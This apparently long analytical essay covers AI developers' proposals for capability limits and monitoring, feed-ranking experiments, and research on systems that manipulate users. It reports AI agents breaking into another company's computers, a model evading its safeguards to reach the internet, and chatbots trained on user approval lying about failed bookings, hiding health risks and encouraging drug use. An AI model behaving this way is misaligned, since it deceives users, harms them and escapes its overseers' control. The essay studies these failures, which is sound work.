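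Amodei answered the same day. *Anthropic CEO pushes back on Axios reporting on AI and free will* (Mills, 2026) reports that he distinguished handing governance to AI, which he opposes, from automating specific tasks, such as driving a car, designing a cancer drug or writing software from start to finish. He wrote that people should never sacrifice "legitimacy or self-determination at the altar of efficiency or security". He thought task automation was clearly desirable in many cases, but said society might want to slow or stop some uses to protect jobs or to keep AI from developing more powerful AI on its own. Axios stood by its report.

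The distinction is useful, because letting a machine drive a car doesn't give it a say in government. But it is hard to apply to government itself, because much of governing consists of tasks. Suppose a welfare office lets AI assess one kind of claim, then all claims, and then draft the rules for assessing them, which a minister signs without reading. Each step automates a task, and by the end the AI is making welfare policy, although nobody decided to hand over governance. Amodei's principle would rule out that result, but the office can't tell from it which step to stop at.

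He also accused unnamed rivals of "vibes-based commercial and political positioning". He said they repeated phrases such as "human control and agency" without changing their products or facing the difficult questions behind the phrases. Constantin (2026) reports in *Amodei says he does not want to ‘surrender human free will’* that Suleyman agreed with him about the slogans.

This charge has some merit. Altman and Pachocki wrote in June that AI should help people pursue their goals, "not become untethered from them" (quoted in Reece, 2026), and that automating everything would be dangerous. Yet OpenAI builds agents that work for hours with little supervision, and some of them broke into another company's computers in July. Wang's statement came from a company that had renamed its AI research arm to emphasise superintelligence. But the same criticism applies to Anthropic. Amodei wrote that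 he did not expect it to be safe for Claude to build successive frontier models fully autonomously, while his company told investors that each version of Claude speeds up the development of the next.

All of them also had commercial reasons for what they said. Mills reports that some AI leaders privately worried that talk of handing decisions to machines would feed a public backlash. Anthropic had listed its shares only the week before. This is a reason to give the companies' actions more weight than their statements, though it doesn't make any of the statements false.

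### OpenAI's two principles

On 30 November both companies published proposals. Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, set out theirs in OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*. They propose two principles for standards that all developers would share:

- **Limits relative to people:** there should be limits on how much smarter than people superintelligence becomes, and these can move as safety techniques improve and human abilities grow.
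- **Safeguards before progress:** a developer should have to demonstrate sufficient safeguards before it goes past each of a series of capability thresholds.

Karnofsky wanted to restrict what a system does, and was happy for it to be as intelligent as possible. The first principle goes further. Altman and Brockman would restrict the system's intelligence, because even a perfectly aligned AI (one that reliably does what people intend) "may also be beyond our control" if it is vastly beyond human understanding. Samuel had taken a similar view of mechanical brains. Yudkowsky's health minister has the same problem, because she can't tell what she is agreeing to, even though her system is obedient and she has the final say.

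To say when a model has reached a threshold, OpenAI suggests using perplexity alongside other tests, and calls it "our closest approximation of model IQ". Perplexity measures how well a language model predicts text. Before each token, the model assigns a probability to every token that might come next. If the tokens that actually came next had probabilities *p*₁, *p*₂ and so on up to *p*ₙ, then:

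log-perplexity = −(ln *p*₁ + ln *p*₂ + … + ln *p*ₙ) ÷ *n*

perplexity = *e* raised to the power of the log-perplexity

Suppose the model gave three such tokens probabilities of 1/2, 1/4 and 1/8. The log-perplexity is (0.69 + 1.39 + 2.08) ÷ 3, or about 1.39, and the perplexity is 4. This is equivalent to choosing among four equally likely tokens each time. Lower scores are better, and a model that gave every correct token a probability of 1 would have a perplexity of 1.

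The Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Calls For Common AI Safety Limits* reports some of OpenAI's log-perplexity figures. GPT-3.5, the model behind the original ChatGPT, scored about 0.99, and GPT-4 scored about 0.91. Below 0.8, OpenAI saw what it calls transformative abilities in mathematics and cybersecurity. One model, at about 0.76, began producing groundbreaking mathematical results after an upgrade. Pachocki says it would have been hard to predict which abilities would appear at which score. He expects more to appear between 0.70 and 0.68 but does not know what they will be, and OpenAI may not be testing for them.

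This is a good reason for stopping at some agreed score until safety work catches up. Pachocki proposes that developers commit to a first limit and not pass it until their ability to understand and monitor models reaches a concrete milestone. Developers now monitor a model partly by reading its chain of thought for signs that it is planning something it shouldn't. Pachocki expects current methods of auditing models to become less effective, and suggests that the milestone could be a successor to chain-of-thought monitoring.

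He is also frank about the measure's faults. Mint's *What is perplexity metric* lists four of them:

- Laboratories test their models on different texts, so their scores are hard to compare.
- The score doesn't correspond to any task that people care about.
- Chain-of-thought reasoning makes a model far more capable without improving its score.
- Nobody knows the lowest possible score, and near it a small improvement may bring a large gain in ability.

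The third fault is a serious problem for a limit, because a company could stop at the agreed score and keep making its model more capable by other means. Outsiders also can't verify OpenAI's figures, which come from its internal code, according to InfoCom's *Η OpenAI προτείνει όρια και δικλίδες ασφαλείας για την υπερνοημοσύνη* (2026).

Perplexity is a particularly odd measure for a limit "relative to people". Buck Shlegeris and colleagues found in 2022 that humans were worse at predicting the next token than even fairly small language models of the time, and models have improved greatly since. By this measure, AI passed people years ago, when it was still much worse than people at most work. Perplexity can help show that one model is more capable than another, but developers would need other evidence to judge how far ahead of people a model is.

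Some critics of the industry still welcomed the disclosure. In *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, Mowshowitz (2026) calls perplexity a good candidate for one of several measures. He quotes a commenter from METR, an organisation that tests AI models, who doubted that perplexity was exactly the right measure but preferred it to computing power. Much of the recent acceleration seems to come from using computing power more efficiently, which a cap like Aguirre's would miss.

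### Who would enforce a limit?

OpenAI says it would prefer no superintelligence to one that made people lose control of their future. In the same essay, it says that it is imperative to keep building smarter AI. These positions are consistent if OpenAI can recognise when it has to stop, and will then stop even if its rivals don't. It did pause training and evaluation of its most capable models in September, which it says put it at a real competitive disadvantage, but only after one of them had got around its safeguards and reached the internet. OpenAI asks for shared standards so that cautious companies don't fall behind, which largely concedes Mowshowitz's point about competition. But it doesn't specify who would enforce them or what governments would do, as InfoCom notes.

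Amodei's proposal, published a few hours earlier, gives governments a larger role. The law would require companies to assess risks before they train or internally deploy advanced models, and to give independent evaluators the kind of access that employees have. Authorities could block a model that independent testers found unsafe. Companies might also have to wait 60 to 90 days before using a powerful new model to develop its successor, according to Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown* (2026). Anthropic has voluntarily adopted a 14-day version of this wait and has delayed pre-training its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January. These steps are a real disadvantage for a company in a close race, but they are much smaller than what Amodei thinks the law might require of every company.

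Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, also argues that competition can promote safety. When a recruit joins Anthropic because of a safety practice, he asks them to tell the companies they turned down why. After a few such messages, he says, those companies become much more interested in the practice. He calls this a "Race to the Top". It probably works best for practices that require little sacrifice, such as publishing a risk report. It is less likely to persuade a rival to pause for six weeks while others continue. Amodei also accepts that staying in the lead, which gives Anthropic its influence, speeds up the field.

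Some critics think slowing down is not enough. Greg Casar, a Democratic congressman from Texas, responded that "we must ban AI too powerful for humans to control", and he and Senator Bernie Sanders have a bill that would do this. Under a ban, officials would not have to decide how far AI may surpass people, but they would still have to decide which systems are too powerful to control. Amodei thinks that stopping development is neither feasible nor desirable, partly because authoritarian states might then build such systems first. The same worry applies, less strongly, to his own proposal to limit the speed of development, and he wants the United States to seek an agreement with China on AI safety while keeping its controls on chip exports.

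## Do feeds produce what their designers intend?

A limit on AI works only if the people who set it get roughly the result they intended. Social media companies have spent years setting rules for software and observing the effects, so their feeds are a good test of the claim that humans determine what a system does (the outcome claim).

### How a ranking system orders posts

When someone opens her feed, a ranking system decides which posts she will see and in what order. A typical one works like this:

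1. It gathers candidates, such as recent posts from accounts she follows and popular ones from accounts she doesn't.
2. For each post, a trained model predicts how likely she is to react in each of several ways, such as liking it or commenting on it.
3. The system multiplies each probability by a weight that employees have chosen, and adds up the results.
4. It sorts the posts by score and puts the highest at the top.

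The third step is a short formula:

score = sum of (weight × predicted probability)

Suppose post A shows a friend's new kitchen and post B complains about cyclists. The model gives the user a 10 per cent chance of liking A and a 1 per cent chance of commenting on it. For B, the chances are 4 per cent and 5 per cent. If a like has a weight of 1 and a comment has a weight of 5, the scores are:

A: (1 × 0.10) + (5 × 0.01) = 0.15

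B: (1 × 0.04) + (5 × 0.05) = 0.29

The feed ranks the complaint, B, above the kitchen post, A. If employees cut the weight of a comment to 0.5, A scores 0.105 and B scores 0.065, so the kitchen post ranks higher. The two posts tie when a comment is worth 1.5 likes.

Employees set the weights, and the model learns the probabilities from users' past behavior, but nobody controls what people post in response. Someone who notices that her post about her kitchen got no attention may complain about cyclists next time. A newspaper or political party that depends on attention will probably notice sooner which posts get it.

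### Facebook's 2018 change

In January 2018 Facebook announced that its News Feed would favour "meaningful social interactions" between friends and family. Adam Mosseri, who ran News Feed, said the aim was to make it "more about connecting with people and less about consuming media in isolation" (Mosseri, 2018, *Facebook Recently Announced a Major Update to News Feed; Here’s What’s Changing*). Mark Zuckerberg, the chief executive, said research had found that watching videos passively was worse for people's well-being than interacting with others. He expected the change to reduce the time people spent on Facebook.

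The company also had a commercial motive. *Facebook Tried to Make Its Platform a Healthier Place* (Hagey and Horwitz, 2021), a Wall Street Journal article drawing on internal documents, reports that comments, likes and reshares had declined through 2017. Staff never worked out exactly why, and they feared that users might eventually leave.

Facebook had to turn "meaningful" into numbers, and it took just over a month to do so. According to Metz, in *Likes, anger emojis and RSVPs*, the company surveyed more than 69,000 people in five countries about which interactions they found meaningful. It also ran experiments that gave some posts extra likes or comments, and used the results to predict how much more people would post themselves. The weights therefore reflected partly what users valued and partly what kept them posting. The scale for the first half of 2018 was:

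| Interaction | Points |
|---|---|
| Like | 1 |
| Reaction emoji, or a reshare with no added text | 5 |
| Reply to an event invitation | 15 |
| "Significant" comment, message or reshare | 30 |

Facebook then multiplied the points by a number based on how close the two people were, such as 0.5 for members of the same group and 0.3 for strangers. A comment could count as significant if it had at least five different words or parts of words. So if two strangers traded five-word insults under a news story, each insult could earn 30 × 0.3 = 9 points, while a like earned 1 point before any multiplier. The survey had found that people cared more about whom they interacted with than about how, but a comment earned enough points to outweigh the discount for strangers.

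Facebook got some of the results it wanted. Hagey and Horwitz report that the change slowed the fall in comments and mostly increased the number of people who used Facebook each day. Users also found posts from close friends more meaningful and trustworthy than posts from distant acquaintances. But in repeated surveys that summer, many users said their feeds had got worse.

Publishers and politicians adapted too. Jonah Peretti, who ran the online publisher BuzzFeed, emailed Facebook that autumn to complain that the new ranking rewarded divisive posts. One of BuzzFeed's successes was a list titled "21 Things That Almost All White People are Guilty of Saying", which drew 16,000 comments, many from people attacking BuzzFeed or arguing with one another about race. Peretti said his staff felt "pressure to make bad content or underperform".

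Facebook's researchers heard similar complaints from political parties in several countries. One Polish party estimated that the change had raised the negative share of its posts from half to 80 per cent. Spanish parties told the researchers that harsh attacks on opponents got the most engagement.

These people had reasons to blame Facebook. BuzzFeed had lost 13 per cent of its traffic in half a year, and a party that runs a nasty campaign may prefer to blame an algorithm for it. Outside events also mattered. A security company found that insults and threats on Spanish political pages rose by 43 per cent in 15 months, but those months followed clashes over Catalan independence. A Facebook spokesman pointed out that partisan divisions in society had been growing since long before Facebook existed.

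Facebook's own data supported part of Peretti's complaint. In November 2018, a researcher there found that links to BuzzFeed got more clicks when the comments on them were more negative, and that the same was true for 13 other popular publishers and sites, as Metz describes. This is good evidence that outrage drew clicks, but it doesn't show how much of the outrage the new weights caused.

### What Facebook repaired and what it left alone

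In April 2019 a Facebook data scientist proposed limiting the spread of posts that reach people through long chains of reshares. His colleagues later found a more specific cause in the ranking, which gave a post extra points if the model predicted that people further down the chain would also share or comment on it. Tests showed that removing these points for political and health posts reduced the spread of false content, and Facebook removed them for those subjects in the spring of 2020. It was also making changes in a few countries at risk of violence, including Myanmar.

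Anna Stepanov, who led a team working on these problems, asked Zuckerberg to extend the repair. She wrote afterwards that he was open to testing the idea but would not launch it if there was "a material tradeoff with MSI impact". MSI, short for meaningful social interactions, was the measure the repair was meant to correct. Facebook did not announce until August 2021 that it was gradually expanding tests that gave less weight to predicted comments and shares on political posts.

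The history of the "angry" emoji is similar. Merrill and Oremus (2021), in the Washington Post article *Five points for anger, one for a ‘like’*, report that in 2017 Facebook made each of its new reaction emojis worth five likes. Techdirt's *Let Me Rewrite That For You* objects that the headline suggests Facebook singled out anger, when the same weight applied to "love" and "sad". The correction is fair and makes the case more useful for judging control, because the engineers wanted more reactions of every kind and got more anger as a side effect.

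Zuckerberg suggested that users click "angry" to show that they disliked a post. Facebook's ranking system counted the click in the post's favour, so a user who followed his advice would see more posts like it.

By 2019 Facebook's data scientists had found that angry reactions were much more common on misinformation and other harmful posts. Managers dropped a plan that year to reduce the weight of an angry reaction in ranking posts worldwide. In 2020 they cut it to 1.5 likes and then, in September, to zero. Users then saw less misinformation and graphic violence, and their activity on Facebook did not change. However, users clicked "angry" only 429 million times a week, compared with 63 billion likes, so this result is weak evidence of what a larger change would have cost the company.

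### Lost control or a choice?

James Barnes, a former employee, told Hagey and Horwitz that Facebook had become so complex that the company did not understand how the 2018 change might backfire. This is believable for the first few months. Employees had set the exact weights but did not predict the results, because those depended on what millions of people would write once they learned what the weights rewarded.

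A mistake is a much less believable explanation for 2020 than for 2018. By 2020, staff had identified causes, tested repairs and told the chief executive, and the repairs worked where Facebook made them. Facebook still had to decide how much engagement to give up, and on this evidence it chose to leave part of its 2018 mistake in place.

One fault in the same ranking system fits the description of lost control better. When Facebook's software classified a post as harmful, it could halve the post's score to push it down the feed. The average post scored a few hundred points, but in 2019 a data scientist discovered that scores had no upper limit and a few reached a billion. Half a billion points is still enough to put a post at the top, so the company couldn't correct some of the worst cases, though it had believed it could. Merrill and Oremus quote an employee's reaction: "Scary thought: civic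 demotions not working."

The 2018 change to Facebook's feed was a moderate success if it was meant to slow the decline in engagement, but the company's own staff thought it had failed to improve users' well-being. The two aims were easy to confuse because Facebook measured both by counting interactions.

Cameron, Wodinsky and DeGeurin, in *Here's What the Facebook Papers Say About the Ranking Algorithms*, describe a 2018 presentation in which a Facebook employee wrote that usage "immediately drops" without ranking, which made switching it off unattractive to the company. The employee also argued that ranking had changed what a Facebook friend was. Because the software hides most of a dull acquaintance's posts, people can add him without cluttering their feeds, so they collect friends they hardly care about. Colleagues disagreed in the comments, but if the employee was right, a system for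 showing people their friends' posts had changed whom they counted as friends.

### Whether users want what the ranking selects

People who defend engagement as a proxy say that what users click shows what they want. *Engagement, user satisfaction, and the amplification of divisive content on social media* (Milli, Carroll and colleagues, 2025) tested this on Twitter, now X, by asking users directly. At about that time, Twitter ranked tweets using predictions of ten kinds of engagement, including whether a user would linger on a tweet for at least two minutes.

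In February 2023 the researchers recruited 806 American users. A browser extension collected the first ten tweets that the ranking system would have shown each user. The researchers also collected the ten newest tweets from accounts the user followed, mixed the two sets together, and asked the user about each tweet.

Milli and colleagues found that the ranked tweets expressed more anger, by 0.47 standard deviations, and more hostility towards the reader's political opponents or allies, by 0.24. A standard deviation measures how much individual answers typically vary. Readers also felt slightly worse about their political opponents after reading the ranked tweets.

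When asked whether they wanted to see tweets like the ones they were shown, users rated the ranked tweets slightly higher overall than the newest tweets, by 0.06 standard deviations. But they rated the ranked political tweets 0.18 standard deviations lower than the newest political tweets.

The researchers then sorted each user's tweets by what she said she wanted to see. Anger and hostility fell, but mostly because tweets from the other side disappeared. Attacks on the reader's opponents were about as common as before. Ranking by stated wishes instead of clicks would give designers a better proxy for what users want, but it might also show users less from people they disagree with. The result is tentative because the researchers had only about twenty tweets per user to choose from, and Twitter's ranking had picked half of them.

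*Value misalignment in X's feed algorithm is a reflection of value tensions* (Epstein, Jahanbakhsh and colleagues, 2026), a newer audit, suggests how the ranking goes wrong. The researchers studied the feeds of 715 American users of X in September and October 2024. They asked the users which of 19 basic values, such as caring and tradition, mattered to them, and used a language model to identify the values expressed in each post. They then compared how the values ranked for users and in their feeds, using a correlation that runs from −1 for opposite orders to +1 for identical ones.

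Posts from accounts people chose to follow matched their values moderately well, with an average correlation of 0.30. But the values that X's ranking favoured within those posts correlated negatively with the users' own (−0.15). The mismatch was larger for Democrats than for Republicans, and it disappeared for Republicans in a repeat of the study.

Epstein and colleagues think replies may be the cause. People mostly like and repost things that fit their values, but they often reply in order to argue. X gives a predicted reply up to 27 times the weight of a predicted like. Suppose a user has a 10 per cent chance of liking a post she agrees with and a 0.2 per cent chance of replying to it. The post scores 0.10 + (27 × 0.002), or about 0.15. A post that annoys her might have a 1 per cent chance of getting a like and a 1 per cent chance of getting a reply, and would score 0.01 + (27 × 0.01) =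 0.28. The annoying post ranks higher, and if she replies to it, the model learns to predict more replies from her.

This would explain how a system can follow its users' behaviour closely and still give them what they say they don't want. But the researchers haven't tested the loop itself, and they recorded only 961 likes, reposts and replies from 149 people for this part of the study.

### Experiments on political attitudes

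Audits like these measure what people see and how they feel about it in the moment. To find out whether a feed changes people's politics, researchers have to change the feed for randomly chosen users and compare them with the rest.

*How do social media feed algorithms affect attitudes and behavior* (2023) reports an experiment that Andrew Guess and colleagues ran on Facebook and Instagram during the 2020 American election, in cooperation with the company that owns both. The researchers gave some consenting users a chronological feed instead of the usual ranked one. Those users spent much less time on the platforms. They saw more political posts and more posts from untrustworthy sources, and on Facebook they saw fewer uncivil posts, but their political attitudes did not measurably change. In a companion experiment, described by Princeton SPIA (2023), the researchers removed all reshared posts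 from the feeds of 23,000 Facebook users for three months. This greatly changed what people saw but again had no detectable effect on their opinions, even though reshares were what had worried Facebook's own staff.

Bagchi, Menczer and colleagues (2024) later criticized the timing of the main experiment in *Social media algorithms can curb misinformation, but do they?* They pointed out that Facebook had made emergency changes to its ranking after the election to slow the spread of false claims about voter fraud, and that Guess and colleagues had not accounted for this. For part of the experiment, the ranked feed was therefore unusually good at keeping out misinformation. According to Courthouse News, Michael Wagner, the project's appointed independent observer, said that Facebook had announced the changes publicly but that the researchers had not discussed them much.

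The criticism mainly affects the finding that the ranked feed showed people less content from untrustworthy sources. It weakens the finding on attitudes less, because users still saw quite different posts in the two feeds. It also shows how hard it is for outsiders to check what a company's system does. According to University College Dublin, the critics argue that because platforms don't have to announce important changes to their algorithms, a company could improve its feed while it knew researchers were watching.

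Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues (2026) ran their study, *The political effects of X's feed algorithm*, without the platform's help. They paid 4,965 American users of X to stay on either the ranked or the chronological feed for about seven weeks in the summer of 2023. X let users choose between the two, and about a quarter of the participants had been on the chronological feed beforehand, so the researchers could measure the effects of both turning the ranking on and turning it off.

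Turning it on moved opinions to the right. Compared with people who stayed on the chronological feed, those who switched to the ranked one were:

- 4.7 percentage points more likely to give priority to issues that Republicans emphasised, such as immigration and crime
- 5.5 points more likely to call the criminal investigations into Donald Trump unacceptable
- 7.4 points less likely to view Ukraine's president favourably

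Across all the questions on policy and current events, the shift was 0.12 standard deviations, roughly enough to move someone from 50th to 55th place in a line of a hundred people. Most of the shift seemed to come from Republicans and independents. The switch did not change which party people identified with or how they felt about the other party.

Switching from the ranked feed to the chronological one did not move users back to the left. Gauthier and colleagues attribute this to whom users follow. The ranked feed showed more posts from conservatives and political activists and far fewer from news organisations, and users who switched to it began to follow more conservative activists. A chronological feed shows posts from accounts users follow, so those who then turned the ranking off would still see these activists' posts.

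This explanation is plausible, but the researchers never turned ranking on and then off for the same person. The people who started on the chronological feed had chosen it, and they may differ from other users in ways that a survey can't measure. If the explanation is right, it matters a great deal for control, because an engineer could restore the old settings in a minute without restoring the old results. It would also explain why Guess and colleagues found no change in attitudes when they turned ranking off for people who had used it for years.

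Nobody has shown that X's designers wanted this result. The company's owner, Elon Musk, endorsed Trump about a year after the experiment, but an earlier study found that Twitter's ranking had already favoured right-wing posts in 2016, under different owners. Users would see much the same posts whether a company tilted its feed on purpose or a formula that rewards replies tilted it by accident, so researchers can't tell from feeds alone whether a tilt was intended.

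### Reducing hostility on purpose

*Social Media Algorithms Can Shape Affective Polarization via Exposure to Antidemocratic Attitudes* (Piccardi, Saveski and colleagues, 2024; later version published in *Science*, 2025) describes another group of researchers' attempt to produce a particular political effect. In the summer of 2024, they used a browser extension to rearrange X's feed as people opened it. A language model scored each political post on eight kinds of hostile or undemocratic content, such as support for partisan violence and opposition to working with the other party. Posts that showed at least four of these made up about a tenth of an average feed.

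The 1,256 participants used X as usual for three days. For the next seven days, the extension moved the hostile posts far down some people's feeds and added more of them to others', while comparison groups kept their normal feeds. Before and after, everyone rated their feelings towards supporters of the other party from 0 (cold) to 100 (warm).

People who saw fewer hostile posts ended up 2.1 degrees warmer than their comparison group, and people who saw more ended up 2.5 degrees colder. The researchers calculate that Americans' feelings have taken about three years to cool by as much. The true effect of reducing hostile posts could plausibly be anywhere from 0.2 to 4.1 degrees. People who saw fewer of these posts also reported less anger and sadness while using the feed, but this effect was gone by the final survey.

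Of the experiments on feeds, this one best supports the outcome claim. The new ranking had the effect the researchers predicted, partly because they measured hostility fairly directly, while Facebook in 2018 had hoped that well-being would follow from comments. A platform has little excuse for saying it can't do the same, since outsiders did it with a browser extension.

A platform might still object that showing fewer hostile posts would lose it money. Piccardi and colleagues found no statistically significant change in time spent, likes or reshares, but this does not prove that there was none. People who saw fewer hostile posts reshared 0.46 per cent of what they saw, compared with 0.74 per cent in their comparison group. That gap could be chance in an experiment this small, and an executive would want to know whether it was before applying the change to everyone.

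### Why large changes in feeds can have small effects on opinions

Most of these experiments greatly changed what people saw but had little effect on what they thought. Piccardi and colleagues cut exposure to hostile posts by 91 per cent, and participants' feelings shifted by only two degrees on a 100-degree scale. Half of their participants had their X feed open for less than 20 minutes a day, which left many hours for other influences, such as talking to relatives or watching the news. People also form their party loyalties over many years, so a few weeks of different posts are unlikely to undo them.

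An average can also hide a large effect on a few people. *Untrustworthy sources on Facebook and Instagram in 2020* (2026), an analysis of data on all active American adult users, found that most people saw little from sources that repeatedly published misinformation, while a small group saw a great deal. An experiment that cut this exposure by about 70 per cent had no measurable effect on attitudes. Suppose 50 users in every 1,000 see nearly all the false posts, and removing the posts would make each of them 10 degrees warmer towards the other party. The average would rise by only half a degree. An experiment the size of Piccardi's can measure an average only to within about two degrees, so it would probably not detect the change.

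If feeds shape whom people follow, much of their effect may also occur before a study begins. Experiments in which people stop using a platform altogether avoid some of this problem, because participants lose the accounts they follow as well as the ranking. Gauthier and colleagues cite one from 2018 in which people who gave up Facebook became less polarised. In another, during the 2020 election, people who gave it up reported slightly less net support for Trump, though the difference did not meet the standard of evidence the researchers had set in advance.

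A more basic difficulty is that these experiments change one reader's feed at a time. The Polish party that made 80 per cent of its posts negative did so to reach everybody's ranked feed. If researchers give one Polish voter a chronological feed, she still reads the party's negative posts, and so does the voter they compare her with. The experiment might find no difference between the two voters even if ranking had made the whole country's politics nastier.

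Only the companies can measure that effect, because they would have to change the ranking for whole countries at once and wait for politicians and publishers to adjust. By September 2018 Facebook was using a different formula in 11 countries, with less emphasis on meaningful social interactions and more on video, according to Metz. It had begun to vary the formula after finding that the original was reducing the number of people in India who used Facebook on Android phones.

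## Can a system learn to change what its users want?

The survey of Twitter users compared a feed with what people said they wanted, which works only if the feed has not already changed what they want. A preference shift is a change in a user's wants that the system causes. It is the hardest case for the instrumental view, because a system designed to satisfy people could succeed by changing what they want, and it would then appear to be working as intended.

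### Clicks now and clicks later

A simple model represents the user as a state that each recommendation can change. Here, the state is her probability of clicking on each kind of post. Suppose a feed can show her a calm post or an outraged one. Her probability of clicking on a calm post stays at 0.5. Her probability of clicking on an outraged post starts at 0.4 and rises by 0.1 with each one she sees, up to 0.8.

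A system that maximises the next click shows her a calm post, because 0.5 is more than 0.4. Her state doesn't move, so it makes the same choice next time. A system that maximises clicks over a longer period compares the totals:

| Showings | Expected clicks, all calm | Expected clicks, all outrage |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.5 | 0.4 |
| 2 | 1.0 | 0.9 |
| 3 | 1.5 | 1.5 |
| 4 | 2.0 | 2.2 |
| 10 | 5.0 | 7.0 |

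The last figure is 0.4 + 0.5 + 0.6 + 0.7 + (6 × 0.8). A system's horizon is the number of steps it takes into account. Calm wins with a horizon of two, the two strategies tie at three, and outrage wins at four or more.

Outrage scores higher only because the clicks gained later more than make up for those lost early. Nobody chose to make the user angrier. The formula has no term for anger, and the engineer who set the horizon at ten may have been thinking of loyal customers.

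The next-click system isn't entirely safe either. Suppose it sometimes shows a post at random to find out whether she likes it. Two outraged posts are enough to raise her probability of clicking on outrage to 0.6. After that, outraged posts are the most likely to get a click at every step, so the system would keep the change going even though it hadn't planned it.

### Experiments on simulated users

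Researchers have studied this problem mostly with simulated users, because they can read a simulated user's preferences directly and don't risk harming anybody. The main experiments date from 2020 to 2024.

A program that predicts clicks can become more accurate by modeling its users better or by making them more predictable. Krueger, Maharaj and Leike (2020), in *Hidden Incentives for Auto-Induced Distributional Shift*, studied when a program would learn to do the second. In one of their tests, a program plays a game against its own previous move. If it cooperates, it loses half a point now and gains a full point in the next round. The researchers set it to count only the current round, so it should never cooperate, and the simplest learning programs almost never did.

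They then trained many programs side by side and from time to time replaced the worst fifth with copies of the best. Each program's own objective still covered only the current round, but this selection in effect lengthened the horizon, and the programs now often cooperated, giving up points in one round to gain more in the next.

In a toy news feed, the same training method predicted clicks more accurately, but it also changed the simulated readers' interests faster and further. Krueger and colleagues had assumed that seeing an article increases a reader's interest in its topic, so the experiment is not evidence that real feeds change people. But it shows that engineers can enlarge such an effect by changing how they train a system, without changing its objective. As a remedy, the researchers tried repeatedly moving the programs between copies of the environment, so that none stayed to collect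 the later reward. This worked in the game but not in the news feed.

Kasirzadeh and Evans (2021), in *User Tampering in Reinforcement Learning Recommender Systems*, offer a test for whether a system exploits its influence on users. The test compares the system with what it would have become if it had learned in a world where recommendations could not affect later preferences. If it would then have recommended something different in at least one situation, it is exploiting what they call user tampering. The ten-step system above fails this test because it would have shown the user calm posts if her click probability for outrage had stayed at 0.4.

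Kasirzadeh and Evans trained their recommender by reinforcement learning, in which a program tries actions, receives a numerical reward and adjusts itself to earn more. The recommender made 30 recommendations to each simulated user, choosing between a left-wing, a centrist and a right-wing source, and earned a reward for each click. A "strong left" user began with a 40 per cent chance of clicking on a left-wing post and a 10 per cent chance of clicking on either of the other kinds. Drawing on research into polarisation, they programmed partisan users to become more partisan whenever the recommender showed them posts from the other side.

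With left-wing users, the recommender spent roughly the first quarter of the session finding out their politics. It then showed them mostly right-wing posts. They seldom clicked on these, but seeing them made them want left-wing posts more, and the recommender showed them those in the second half. It did the reverse with right-wing users. The centrist, whom it could not polarise, mostly got what he already liked.

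A much cruder program earned a similar reward by recommending posts at random for the first third of the session and then sticking to whichever source had done best. The recommender therefore gained little by polarising people, yet it learned to do so each time the researchers retrained it. Kasirzadeh and Evans acknowledge that their simulation is highly abstracted, and here too the researchers had built in the polarising effect.

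Carroll, Dragan and colleagues (2022), in *Estimating and Penalizing Induced Preference Shifts in Recommender Systems*, looked at what it would cost to prevent such shifts. They compared recommenders with short and long horizons, and then added a penalty. The penalised system earned more if its choices would also have suited two other versions of the user: the user as she was at the start, and the user as she would have become if she had seen posts chosen at random. The researchers scored each system by the engagement it achieved and by how well its choices fitted users' original tastes:

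| Simulated recommender | Engagement | Fit with original tastes |
|---|---|---|
| Next click | 5.71 | 1.99 |
| Long horizon | 7.49 | −0.08 |
| Long horizon with penalty | 5.28 | 6.21 |

The long-horizon system had the most engaged users, but its choices had slightly negative value when judged by those users' original tastes. The next-click system pushed users in the same direction, though less strongly. The penalty largely solved the problem. Carroll and colleagues describe the resulting drop in engagement as slight, but it fell from 7.49 to 5.28, a loss of about 30 per cent that would matter to most advertising businesses.

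They also trained a model on records of past clicks, and it predicted fairly well how users' preferences would shift under a recommender that was not in those records. If this worked on real people, a company could check a new ranking system for preference shifts before releasing it. But real people are harder to model, and the researchers had deliberately chosen a setting that rewarded manipulation.

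### Chatbots trained on approval

A chatbot can influence its user with arguments and encouragement as well as by selecting posts. In *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) trained language models to get a thumbs-up from users played by other language models. The main model had already been through safety training and almost always behaved well at the start.

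The chatbot soon learned to tell users it had made a booking when its booking tool had failed, because they couldn't see the error and gave bad ratings if it admitted one. In another setting, users were unsure whether to try something harmful, such as smoking. The researchers set up the experiment so that those who tried it enjoyed it at first and then gave the chatbot higher ratings. The chatbot learned to leave out the risks, and many more users went ahead. Of the experiments, this one comes closest to showing a change in what users want, though the researchers concede that the setup was unrealistic.

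In a therapy setting, some users wanted encouragement for habits such as drug use and rewarded the chatbot for it. Even when only 2 per cent of users did this, the model learned to identify and encourage them while giving everyone else sensible advice. This makes the fault hard to find, because a tester who reads 50 random conversations has a 36 per cent chance (0.98⁵⁰) of seeing none with a susceptible user.

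Attempts to correct the models often worked poorly. Adding examples of safe behaviour had little effect, even when they made up three quarters of the training data. Using another model to remove harmful conversations from the data helped in some settings, but the booking assistant stopped lying and began to talk people out of booking. Standard tests for flattery and toxic language often failed to detect the harmful models.

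Most of this did not change what anyone wanted. The therapy chatbot identified people who already wanted a bad answer and gave it to them. Williams and colleagues also tried horizons of up to ten steps and saw no significant increase in harm, perhaps because the training became unstable. The evidence linking long horizons to manipulation is therefore stronger for simulated feeds than for chatbots.

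### What real products have shown

*Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback* (2025) describes a live experiment on real users with a chatbot trained to earn "love" reactions. A mild version of the training increased these reactions by 9.7 per cent, and a stronger version by 28 per cent. But users tend to leave a "love" reaction as they end a conversation, and messages containing "bye" were twice as likely as the average message to get one. The chatbot began to say "bye" more often, in some cases at every turn.

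*CharacterFlywheel* (2026), a paper on chatbots in commercial use, describes a similar problem. Users often gave a thumbs-up at the end of a conversation, when flattery is common, so a model trained on those ratings would learn to flatter. The developers therefore did not train directly on such signals and used them only as an additional score when ranking candidate replies. An instrumentalist can fairly count this as a success, since people noticed that the proxy was bad and changed how they used it.

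These two papers show that real chatbots can exploit the way people give feedback, but not that the chatbots changed what people wanted. The 2023 experiment on X comes closer, because the ranked feed changed whom people followed. But a system can change its users without having learned to do so for reward. Among the experiments described here, only the simulations provide evidence of that kind of learning.

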